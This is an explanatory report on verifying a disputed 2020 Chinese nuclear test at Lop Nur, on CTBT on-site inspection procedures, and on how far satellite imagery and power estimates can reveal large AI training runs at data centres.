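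On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, DiNanno's colleague, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group in Washington. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw put the time at 09:18 UTC and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He added that the data fit neither a mining blast nor an earthquake, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) identifies the station as Makanchi. It belongs to the International Monitoring System, so the treaty's signatories could already obtain its recordings.

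Once it had an exact time, the CTBTO reported that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tons, and that it could not assess their cause with confidence. This was compatible with its first statement, because a network can register a wave without being able to identify the source. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, reported on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute a test. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as in an explosion, but a natural earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station.

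### What one station can show

A single station is a serious limitation because an earthquake sends out waves unevenly. A slipping fault produces its strongest P waves at 45 degrees to the fault, which is also where its direct S waves are weakest. A station in that direction may record an earthquake that looks like an explosion. A second station in a different direction would probably record stronger S waves if the event was an earthquake. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology work, cites the weak signal and the single station as reasons a natural cause is still possible.

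*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, states that national stations also recorded the event and that such a signal fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. NORSAR's analysis contradicts the claim about earthquakes, and NORSAR is the better authority on seismology. If other stations have clear recordings, publishing them would be the simplest way to strengthen the American case.

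The location is uncertain too. The two positions that the CTBTO gave are about 59 kilometres apart. At a distance of 720 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in the direction of a wave moves its estimated source by

720 × tan(5°) ≈ 63 kilometres

so the two events may have happened in the same place. Both positions are also roughly 100 kilometres south-east of the tunnels and shafts that China used for its last declared tests. This may be another error of the same kind, but it leaves room for a source outside the test site. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that nothing published about the signal is uniquely explosive, uniquely nuclear or even uniquely from the test site.

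Seismologists have no small Chinese test to compare with the June 2020 event. Ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the weakest produced waves about 140 times larger than those of June 2020. The magnitude 4.8 earthquake of February 2022 was a much easier case because stations on several continents recorded it, and Gibbons and colleagues could show that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

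### From magnitude 2.75 to hundreds of tons

Suppose that the signal did come from an explosion packed in hard rock. The standard formula gives

log₁₀(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

so the yield Y is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons. With a multiplier of 1.0, which may suit very small tests better, the answer is 20 tons. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, according to SWP, and Dando's is "tens of tons".

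If China muffled the explosion in a cavity, the yield was larger by the decoupling factor:

| Packed yield | Factor of 20 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 tons | 110 tons | 220 tons | 380 tons |
| 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons | 1,400 tons |

The same signal could therefore correspond to an explosive yield of anywhere from 5 to 1,400 tons. Each step in narrowing that range requires an assumption that can't be checked against the recording.

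The magnitude is uncertain. An error of 0.3 units, which would be unremarkable for one station, changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. SWP calls 2.75 a Richter magnitude, but the formula uses body-wave magnitude, and the two scales can differ for small events. The yield estimate also depends on the rock around the device.

The largest uncertainty is whether there was a cavity. Even if there was, experts disagree about the rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the area well suited to decoupling because the test site is built into a salt lake. But the National Research Council says the site has no thick salt deposits. Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other types of rock. The council expected a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 for such rock, so 70 looks too high.

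SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapon experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion took place in a cavity, and the main reason to believe in a cavity is the American claim that China was hiding a nuclear test. Wright says that without the cavity, a chemical explosion of a few tons would be enough to produce the signal.

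The 12-second gap doesn't settle the matter either. SWP attributes the second signal to the collapse of the cavity. Cavities do sometimes collapse after underground explosions, but an explosion violent enough to bring down the roof may have overloaded the cavity, in which case a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would be too high. A loose roof in cracked rock could perhaps fall even after a well-decoupled explosion, though. Two small earthquakes or two blasts 12 seconds apart would also explain the recording.

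### Satellite pictures and a second look at the data

Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared satellite pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. By the scaling rule for cavities, a fully decoupled 200-ton test needs a chamber with a radius of 12 to 15 metres, so workers would have to remove 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock. If they had done so before March, both pictures would show the same heap of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez acknowledge that China could have used another part of the site.

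A search of earthquake databases found nothing at the test site that day. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6.38 pm local time. But public databases miss many events of magnitude 2.75, so the lack of a record is poor evidence that nothing happened.

Kitov tried to find smaller events by waveform correlation. He knew only the date, from the news, so he reprocessed three days of recordings from an area about 750 kilometres across, using 76 earlier events as templates. The official bulletin listed one event in that area on 22 June, at 10:38 UTC, with a magnitude of 3.87. This is evidently the one Rodgers and Bermudez found. Kitov's software found 12 events on that day and 30 over the three days. Twenty of the 30 happened between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, and Kitov thinks most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

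The signal at 09:18 falls within those working hours, which is a mild reason to consider a chemical blast. Kitov did not match any of his 30 events to the signal, and no analyst had reviewed those events. His templates came from bulletins that began years after China's last declared test, so none was a Chinese nuclear explosion. His search could have missed a test in a tunnel far from any template event.

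No detailed seismological study of the 09:18 signal seems to have appeared since. SWP takes the American accusation seriously, but in August 2026 it still called the evidence inconclusive.

### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.4 near Novaya Zemlya. American intelligence had noticed activity at the Russian test site there, and officials at first thought Russia had probably tested a weapon. Newspapers reported the story by the end of the month, a few weeks before Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that experts recalled this mistake when they heard the accusation against China.

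Using better recordings, seismologists revised the event's location to a point under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found a smaller event about four hours later in nearly the same place, which looked like an ordinary aftershock. Researchers at Columbia University then compared the 1997 event with the last Soviet test, in 1990, using recordings of both from a station in northern Finland. The S waves were much stronger relative to the P waves in the 1997 event than in the test.

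The CIA asked outside experts to review the evidence. They concluded in November that the event was not nuclear and had nothing to do with the activity on land. They were less sure that it was an earthquake, but most seismologists are now sure it was.

Real activity at Novaya Zemlya made a test seem likely before anyone had located the seismic event accurately. The Kara Sea waves were four or five times larger than those of June 2020 and reached several stations, so outside seismologists could check the official account within weeks. For Lop Nur, they have had only one station's recordings and an official's confident conclusion.

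### Radioactivity near North Korea, 2010

In May 2010, stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected fission products in the air, including xenon and, on a Japanese island, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Barium-140 has a half-life of almost 13 days and decays into lanthanum-140, which has a half-life of less than two days. An explosion produces very little lanthanum-140 directly, so the ratio of lanthanum-140's radioactivity to barium-140's shows how long ago the fission took place. The ratio is about 0.35 after one day and 0.88 after four, then levels off near 1.15.

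In 2012, Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer used this clock and the xenon measurements to argue that North Korea had carried out a small nuclear test, probably around 11 May. He estimated a yield of 50 to 200 tons. But a reactor accident or another unusual release can also put short-lived fission products into the air, and winds had mixed the gas before it reached the stations.

A test of that size should have shaken the ground. Seismologists at Columbia searched recordings from a station in north-eastern China, using North Korea's earlier tests as templates, and found no explosion on the days De Geer had suggested. They concluded that any packed explosion near the test site must have been smaller than about a ton. Zhang and Wen then reported a tiny event on 12 May in recordings from other Chinese stations and estimated its yield at about 3 tons. That is consistent with De Geer's 50 to 200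 tons only if North Korea weakened the signal by a factor of roughly 17 to 70, which would again require decoupling.

The Columbia group judged the same event to be more like an earthquake. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test* instead classifies it as a small explosion, as Zhang and Wen did. It uses a network of Chinese stations to place the event within 2 kilometres of North Korea's 2009 test and compares the event's waves with those of nearby explosions and earthquakes.

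Specialists still disagree about this case, despite a second kind of evidence and data from several stations, because nobody has firmly connected the radioactivity to the seismic event. Inspectors at the site might have been able to do so, but North Korea did not admit any.

### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to watch for atmospheric nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear fireball flashes twice because its shock wave heats the surrounding air until the air becomes opaque and briefly hides the fireball. The air then cools and turns transparent again, so a second, longer flash follows. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of such signals before, all from known nuclear explosions.

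This time only one satellite recorded the flash, and it was well past its intended lifetime. The brightness readings from its two light sensors also differed in a way that they had not for earlier explosions. American aircraft sampled the air and found no debris. In 1980, a White House panel led by the engineer Jack Ruina concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

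Many American weapon scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed. Navy researchers thought that underwater microphones had picked up the sound of an explosion, but the government has never published their full report. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. In 2018 De Geer and Wright argued for a nuclear explosion, partly because Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn had traces of radioactive iodine in their thyroids. (Wright is the same analyst who finds the 2020 signal unpersuasive, so he is hardly someone who dismisses every alleged secret test.)

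A test at sea would have violated the 1963 treaty, to which Israel and South Africa, the two main suspects, both belonged. Neither has admitted to a test. The dispute might have ended quickly if a second satellite had detected the flash or an aircraft had found fresh debris. In the 1970s there was no international network to supply other evidence.

### Secret intelligence and open data

American officials and independent seismologists can look at the same recording from Makanchi and reach different conclusions without either side being careless. The reason is that the conclusion also depends on how likely a test seemed beforehand:

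odds after = odds before × (chance of the signal if there was a test / chance of it if there wasn't)

Suppose such a signal is four times as likely if there was a test as if there wasn't. A government whose spies had already convinced it that the odds of a test were even would now put them at 4 to 1, or 80%. An outsider who started at 1 to 50 would end at 4 to 50, or about 7%. An independent and equally suggestive recording from a second station would raise the outsider's estimate to 24%, and one from a third station would raise it to 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show why more open data can eventually persuade people who don't trust the accuser.

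How the Americans found the signal matters just as much. If an intercepted message had led them to expect an explosion at Lop Nur at 09:18, even a faint signal at that minute would be strong evidence. But if they searched years of recordings for anything that looked like an explosion, they were almost certain to find something. Kitov's 30 events in three days correspond to about 3,600 a year in the region. If one in 20 looked like an explosion at a single station, that station would record 180 suspicious events a year even without any nuclear tests.

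Outsiders don't know which of these happened. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. *Science* lists evidence the country might have, such as a picture of a containment vessel, intercepted conversations between weapon scientists, or radioactive gas collected by an American aircraft. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret older data. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the language became much firmer in 2026.

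A government has good reasons to keep its intelligence secret, because publishing an intercept reveals to the other side which conversations the government can hear. But secrecy also removes the check that worked after the Kara Sea event, when outside seismologists could show that the first analysis was wrong. PISM notes that without fully declassified American reports, nobody can rule out that analysts misread the evidence, perhaps by mistaking a large conventional explosion or a subcritical experiment for a nuclear test.

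### What could still decide the Lop Nur case

New air samples can't help settle the accusation, because any xenon-133 released in June 2020 had halved nearly 400 times by the time of DiNanno's speech. Only samples taken in the summer of 2020 could provide useful xenon measurements, and the United States has not published any that support its case.

The best seismic evidence is probably in China. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration has a large network of seismometers and that Chinese seismologists must have finer data on the event. Outsiders have little access to that data. Recordings from stations much closer than Makanchi could be used to locate the event properly and check whether its S waves were weak in every direction. If the event was a natural earthquake, China could strengthen its denial considerably by releasing them.

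SWP takes the accusation more seriously because China has not given a detailed explanation. It also reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to Nevada, and that China and Russia declined. But China is secretive about harmless matters too, so its silence is weak evidence. Seismology has become a sensitive subject there. By July 2026, China had held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studied signals from North Korean tests, on spying charges for nearly two years. His wife says in The Straits Times' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* that officials had interrogated him about this work more than 100 times. Chinese seismologists are therefore unlikely to volunteer recordings from Lop Nur.

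The United States has also pressed China in private. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 25 September 2026 that the two governments had been holding talks about China's arsenal and American doubts about its compliance with the test ban. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), officials met alongside larger gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, where the Americans asked China to respond to the accusation about Lop Nur and proposed new monitoring measures, including radiation sensors and seismic instruments. Another round was due in October.

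Instruments close to the tunnels would make a future event of magnitude 2.75 much easier to identify. They would reveal little about the June 2020 event unless China also shared its old recordings or let someone look for a cavity.

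## How does a remote signal lead to an inspection on the ground?

Once the CTBT is in force, a member state will be able to ask for an international team to search the place where it suspects a nuclear test. At least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council must approve the search, and inspectors must then start work within nine days of the request. They may search at most 1,000 square kilometres, so an inspection is only useful if distant stations have located the suspicious event fairly precisely.

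### From a suspicion to a request

States should first try to settle a suspicion by asking questions. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, a state questioned directly by another has 48 hours to answer. The questioning state can also go through the Executive Council, which passes the question on within 24 hours, gives the suspected state 48 hours to reply and forwards the answer within another 24. If the questioning state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask again, then call for a council meeting.

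A state can request an inspection without asking questions first, as long as it explains why it skipped them. It might well do so, because some of the evidence at a test site disappears within days.

A request for an on-site inspection must give the estimated place, depth and time of the event, with margins of error, and a map of the proposed search area. It must also include all the data it is based on, which can come from the monitoring system, a state's own satellites and instruments, or both. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE IV*, some governments opposed the use of national data during the negotiations because they expected the few states with the best satellites and sensors to use them in a discriminatory way.

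A state that requests an inspection can rely on its own data, but it has to share them. The council receives the request immediately, and every other member state receives it within 24 hours. If the United States had been able to request an inspection at Lop Nur, it would have had to choose between revealing any secret evidence and relying on the seismic signal alone. The treaty also accepts only technical information, so an informant's report would not be enough. This makes it hard to request an inspection of a very small test, such as a hydronuclear experiment, which distant sensors can't detect. The accuser would need something like a satellite picture that pointed to a particular place and time.

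### Four days to decide

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The organisation's director-general informs the suspected state |
| About 3 days | The suspected state explains the event |
| 4 days | The council votes |
| 6 days | The team arrives in the country |
| 9 days | The search begins |
| 25 days after the vote | The team sends a progress report |
| 60 days after the vote | The search ends, unless the council extends it |
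| 130 days after the vote | An extended search ends |

The organisation's staff begin preparing before the vote because two days is very little time to assemble a team and its equipment. The accuser and the suspected state may take part in the council's discussion but may not vote. Approval requires 30 votes in favour, however many members take part, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

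Later votes are easier for the inspectors to win. After the progress report, the search continues unless 26 members vote within three days to stop it. Drilling and an extension beyond 60 days each need 26 votes in favour. A government that wants to protect an ally therefore has its best chance before the inspectors arrive.

The inspection team may have up to 40 people in the country at a time, not counting extra staff for drilling. None of them may be citizens of the accusing or the inspected state. The accusing state can propose an observer, and if the inspected state turns the observer away, the inspection report must record the refusal.

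### Evidence that fades and evidence that stays

The treaty divides the search into phases. Until the progress report, inspectors may look around, take photographs and infrared images, measure radiation, collect samples of soil, water and gas, and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they may also send seismic waves into the ground, use ground-penetrating radar and map small changes in gravity, magnetism and electrical conductivity. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate vote because it is slow, expensive and intrusive.

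Inspectors start mostly with methods for detecting evidence that fades. After an underground explosion, the damaged rock settles and cracks, producing aftershocks far too weak for distant stations to detect. A few portable seismometers can record them and show the inspectors where to look. As after an earthquake, the number of aftershocks per day is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the event. On the thirteenth day there are about a thirteenth as many as on the first, and within weeks there may be too few to help.

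Radioactive gases also fade. Besides xenon, inspectors look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Cosmic rays produce a little of it naturally, but a chemical explosion produces no neutrons, so a large amount of argon-37 in the soil is strong evidence of a nuclear test. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so it decays much more slowly than the xenon isotopes.

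Suppose that the data centre publishes its bulletin two days after a test and the accuser spends two more days asking questions. If every later step takes as long as the treaty allows, the search begins on day 13. A normal inspection ends on day 68 and an extended one on day 138. The share of each isotope left is

(1/2)^(days since the test / half-life)

| Isotope | Day 13 | Day 68 | Day 138 |
|---|---|---|---|
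| Xenon-133m | 2% | None | None |
| Xenon-133 | 18% | 0.01% | None |
| Xenon-131m | 47% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Argon-37 | 77% | 26% | 6% |

("None" means less than a millionth. The table also ignores xenon that forms from radioactive iodine after the explosion, which mainly helps xenon-131m last longer.)

Inspectors who arrive early may still find no gas, because it can take weeks to seep up through several hundred metres of rock. Falling air pressure helps draw it out through cracks. Argon-37 is useful because enough of it may remain to detect when the gas reaches the surface.

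Physical damage lasts much longer. A packed explosion leaves a cavity and a zone of broken rock, and if the roof collapses far enough, a crater forms at the surface. The tester also leaves tunnels or boreholes, cables, roads and heaps of excavated rock. Radioactive debris stays underground for decades, so drilling in the right place can still produce proof after the gases have gone.

Finding the right place is difficult if the cavity is deep and intact. A cavity for a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test in salt could be missing about 144,000 tons of material. At a depth of 900 metres, the change in gravity at the surface directly above it would be

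6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × (1.44 × 10⁸ kg) / (900 m)² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ m/s²

The cavity changes local gravity by about a billionth, less than a portable instrument can reliably measure in the field. Inspectors would do better to send seismic waves into the ground and look for echoes from the cavity, but they can't do that across a thousand square kilometres. They first need aftershocks, gas or traces of digging to show them where to try.

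### How closely the network must locate an event

The search area must be in one piece, cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. A circular search area can be only about 36 kilometres across, because a circle 50 kilometres across would cover almost twice the permitted area. The longest rectangle that uses the full 1,000 square kilometres is roughly 45 by 22 kilometres, with a diagonal of 50 kilometres.

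Under this rule, one search area could not have contained both of the June 2020 events near Lop Nur, because the positions that CTBTO (2026) gives for them are about 59 kilometres apart. An accuser who wanted to search both places would need two inspections, and the treaty doesn't oblige a state to accept two at the same time. If the first lasted the normal 60 days, almost all the xenon-133 at the second place would be gone before inspectors arrived.

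Neither position is exact. Liang quotes a warning from NORSAR that the location "cannot be tightly constrained". Suppose that the direction from the station in Kazakhstan was uncertain by 5 degrees, or 63 kilometres either way, and the distance by 10 kilometres. The source could then be anywhere in an ellipse 126 kilometres long and 20 wide. Its area would be

π × 63 × 10 ≈ 2,000 square kilometres

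This is twice the permitted area, and because of the limit on length it would take three inspections to cover.

More stations would make the area to search much smaller. With four stations, American researchers achieved a typical error of 15 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 700 square kilometres and fits inside one search area, but a team of 40 would still have about 18 square kilometres to search per person.

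The remote network therefore only has to narrow the search enough for a small team to look for proof that a nuclear test took place. *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (Scoop, 2024) quotes Floyd as saying that "definitive evidence can only be gained on the ground". That is fair for a well-sealed underground test but too strong for one in the atmosphere.

### What the host can keep closed

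The inspected state has to help the team, but it has a right to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. It can cover equipment and limit radiation measurements to showing whether particular isotopes are present. It can also declare separate sites of up to 4 square kilometres each off limits, up to a total of 50 square kilometres, or a twentieth of a full-sized search area.

A cavity about 50 metres across would easily fit inside such a site. But inspectors may place instruments right up to its boundary, and no point in a square site of 4 square kilometres is more than 1 kilometre from the edge, so aftershocks would still reach the instruments. If the team shows that it needs to go inside, the host must let some inspectors in for specific tasks, under conditions the two sides negotiate. The host makes the final decision about access, but if it restricts access, it must try to show in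 some other way that it has complied.

The team may fly over the area for no more than 12 hours in total, with binoculars, cameras and position-finding equipment. It needs the host's agreement to fly with radiation detectors, infrared cameras or magnetic sensors. These limits are serious in rough country, where an aircraft could survey in an afternoon what would take people on foot several weeks.

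The inspectors report facts and describe how much access they had, but they don't decide whether the host broke the treaty. The host gets 48 hours to comment on a draft. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection.

### Three full rehearsals

The CTBTO has held three full field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026. The Namibia exercise involved nearly 250 experts and about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). Floyd told Kommersant that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. The scenario was a suspected nuclear test in a fictional dispute. One group planned the scenario and planted evidence in the desert, without using nuclear material. Others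 played the inspectors, the inspected state and the governments that had asked for the search.

The CTBTO runs smaller exercises to prepare for full ones. For three weeks in 2024, 40 people played inspectors in the hills of northern Hungary, searching an area of 382 square kilometres. Scoop reports that the exercise involved more than 130 participants and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment. At the time, the CTBTO planned to hold its next full exercise in 2025, but it took place in 2026.

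Exercises like these can show whether the inspectors' methods work together and whether a team can find deliberately hidden clues. They are a weaker test of speed, because some of the equipment for Namibia travelled by sea, while in a real inspection the team would have to reach the country within six days of the request. An actor playing an uncooperative official also has much less to lose than a government hiding a bomb test. The Namibian exercise was due to run until 20 November 2026, and the CTBTO still has to evaluate the results.

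### Could an accuser get 30 votes?

Critics of the treaty argue that an accuser may never find 30 votes against a powerful state. The council's seats are divided among six regions:

| Region | Seats |
|---|---|
| Africa | 10 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 |

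Suppose the United States requested an inspection in China, both were on the council, and Russia, also a member, supported China. The other nine members from North America and Western Europe might vote in favour, along with the other six from Eastern Europe and three American allies in Asia and the Pacific. With its own vote, the United States would then have 19 votes. It would have four days to win 11 more from the remaining 30 members, most of them from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. Governments that didn't want to offend either side could abstain, which would help China.

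Supporters reply that an easier vote would invite harassment. A rival could use an ordinary earthquake as a pretext to send 40 foreigners into the area around a military base for weeks, and the Vienna bulletin lists around 36,000 events a year to choose from. However, the treaty also lets the council penalize a country whose request it finds frivolous or abusive. It can charge the country for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from the council for a time. These penalties would deter some abuse even if the council needed fewer votes to approve an inspection.

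Thirty votes is also fewer than the council usually requires, since most decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 favours the accuser much more, since an inspection on suspicion goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Yet no state asked for such an inspection in that convention's first 25 years, so an easier vote evidently doesn't make governments willing to accuse one another.

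Supporters also say that a refusal would itself be evidence of a violation. This is a good argument if the council approves an inspection and the suspected state keeps the team out, because the state would then be breaking a clear obligation. But a very secretive government might refuse even with nothing nuclear to hide. The argument is much weaker if the vote fails, because the suspected state hasn't refused anything and the result may only show how many allies it has on the council.

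A failed request would still have some value, because the accuser would have to show its data to the other members and the suspected state would have 72 hours to explain the event. A state planning a test also can't know in advance how clear the signal will be or how 49 other governments will vote. The critics' argument is strongest when the signal is faint, as it was in June 2020, because Council members then have a defensible reason to abstain. But a faint signal is also when inspectors on the ground could add most to the evidence.

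## What can be observed of a large AI training run from outside?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days draws about 45 megawatts, roughly an eighteenth of San Diego's average demand. It needs a large building, a strong electricity supply and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which commercial satellites can photograph. But any large data centre needs these too, and nobody has shown that distant sensors can distinguish a training run from a data centre's other work.

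### How much power a run needs

The number of chips depends on the size of the run and the time available:

chips = FLOP / (speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) needs

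10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, then

power = 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

Newer chips do more computation with the same energy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the computers at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), use 946 megawatts. Their Nvidia B200 and B300 chips can do the work of about 1.1 million H100s, so each H100's worth of computation takes 0.85 kilowatts before cooling. At that rate, the computers for the same run would need about 27 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40%, for a total of between 33 and 38 megawatts. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 14,000 B200s would be enough for the run.

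An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit numbers assumed here, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8 bits. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the run would need about half the power, or less than 20 megawatts on the newer chips.

A training run needs more power on less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 16-bit run would therefore need about 67 megawatts there for the computers alone. Converting power into FLOP depends on the chip, much as converting seismic magnitude into yield depends on the rock.

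### What shows from above

| Sign | Who can see it | Detail needed | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, large buildings | Anyone, in free satellite images | 10-metre pixels | Warehouses, factories |
| Substation | Anyone who buys images | 50-centimetre pixels | Substations that supply neighbouring sites |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone who buys images | 50 centimetres for large fans, under 30 for small ones | Any large data centre |
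| Gas turbines | Anyone who buys images or hires an aeroplane | 50-centimetre pixels | Ordinary power stations |
| Heat | Governments, customers of thermal-imaging companies | A few metres | Cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| Electricity demand | The power company and grid operator | Meter readings | Aluminium smelters and other steady users |
| Permits | Anyone, where governments publish them | Documents | Other data centres and power projects |
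| Purchases and staff | Suppliers, lenders, employees, spies | Records or testimony | Any cloud-computing business |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. These features are much easier to recognise at a site that analysts already suspect.

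A verifier could also spot a new site long before its first training run. Large AI data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from May 2024, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, with nothing to identify the site as a future data centre.

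Once the location was public, images became a good check on the company's claims. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

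The other case is Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two data centres in Memphis. The local power company had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as big as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity, which matched the power company's plans.

Residents of Memphis cared more about the gas turbines. The company had permission for 15, but photographs taken from a hired aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and an image from that October shows 12. A foreign government could hardly send an aeroplane over Memphis, but it could count turbines in satellite images.

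An analyst relying on a checklist that required a power supply next to the building would have ruled out Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres in the world. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, found neither a substation nor turbines in a picture of the site. SpaceXAI had put its power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that power lines connect it to the data centre.

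### Estimating power from cooling fans

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI first identifies the type of equipment, then counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Epoch AI then calculates

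computer power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = computer power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The peak overhead is normally 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts, so the capacity is

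(144,480 / 3) × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The estimate can also be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of figures from other sources. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same figures. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that its figure for computer power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

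That is accurate enough to challenge a large exaggeration. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, although Musk had claimed a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts by November, second to a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

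But the method is much too coarse to detect a single run at a site that large. An error of a factor of 1.4 either way would put Colossus 2 anywhere between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts, while the 10²⁶-FLOP run would use less than 40 megawatts.

Ordinary photographs also can't show how fast the fans are turning. They show how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, which may be far more than the computers are producing that day.

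### Heat seen from orbit

Infrared images could help show whether a data centre is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) is a sales article from a company that offers such images to investors. It claims that pictures with 3.5-metre pixels can reveal which coolers and substations are in use, often days or weeks before an operator announces that a site has opened. SatVu gives no error rate and does not compare its images with measured power use. It also says its monitoring works in any weather, although thick cloud blocks infrared light.

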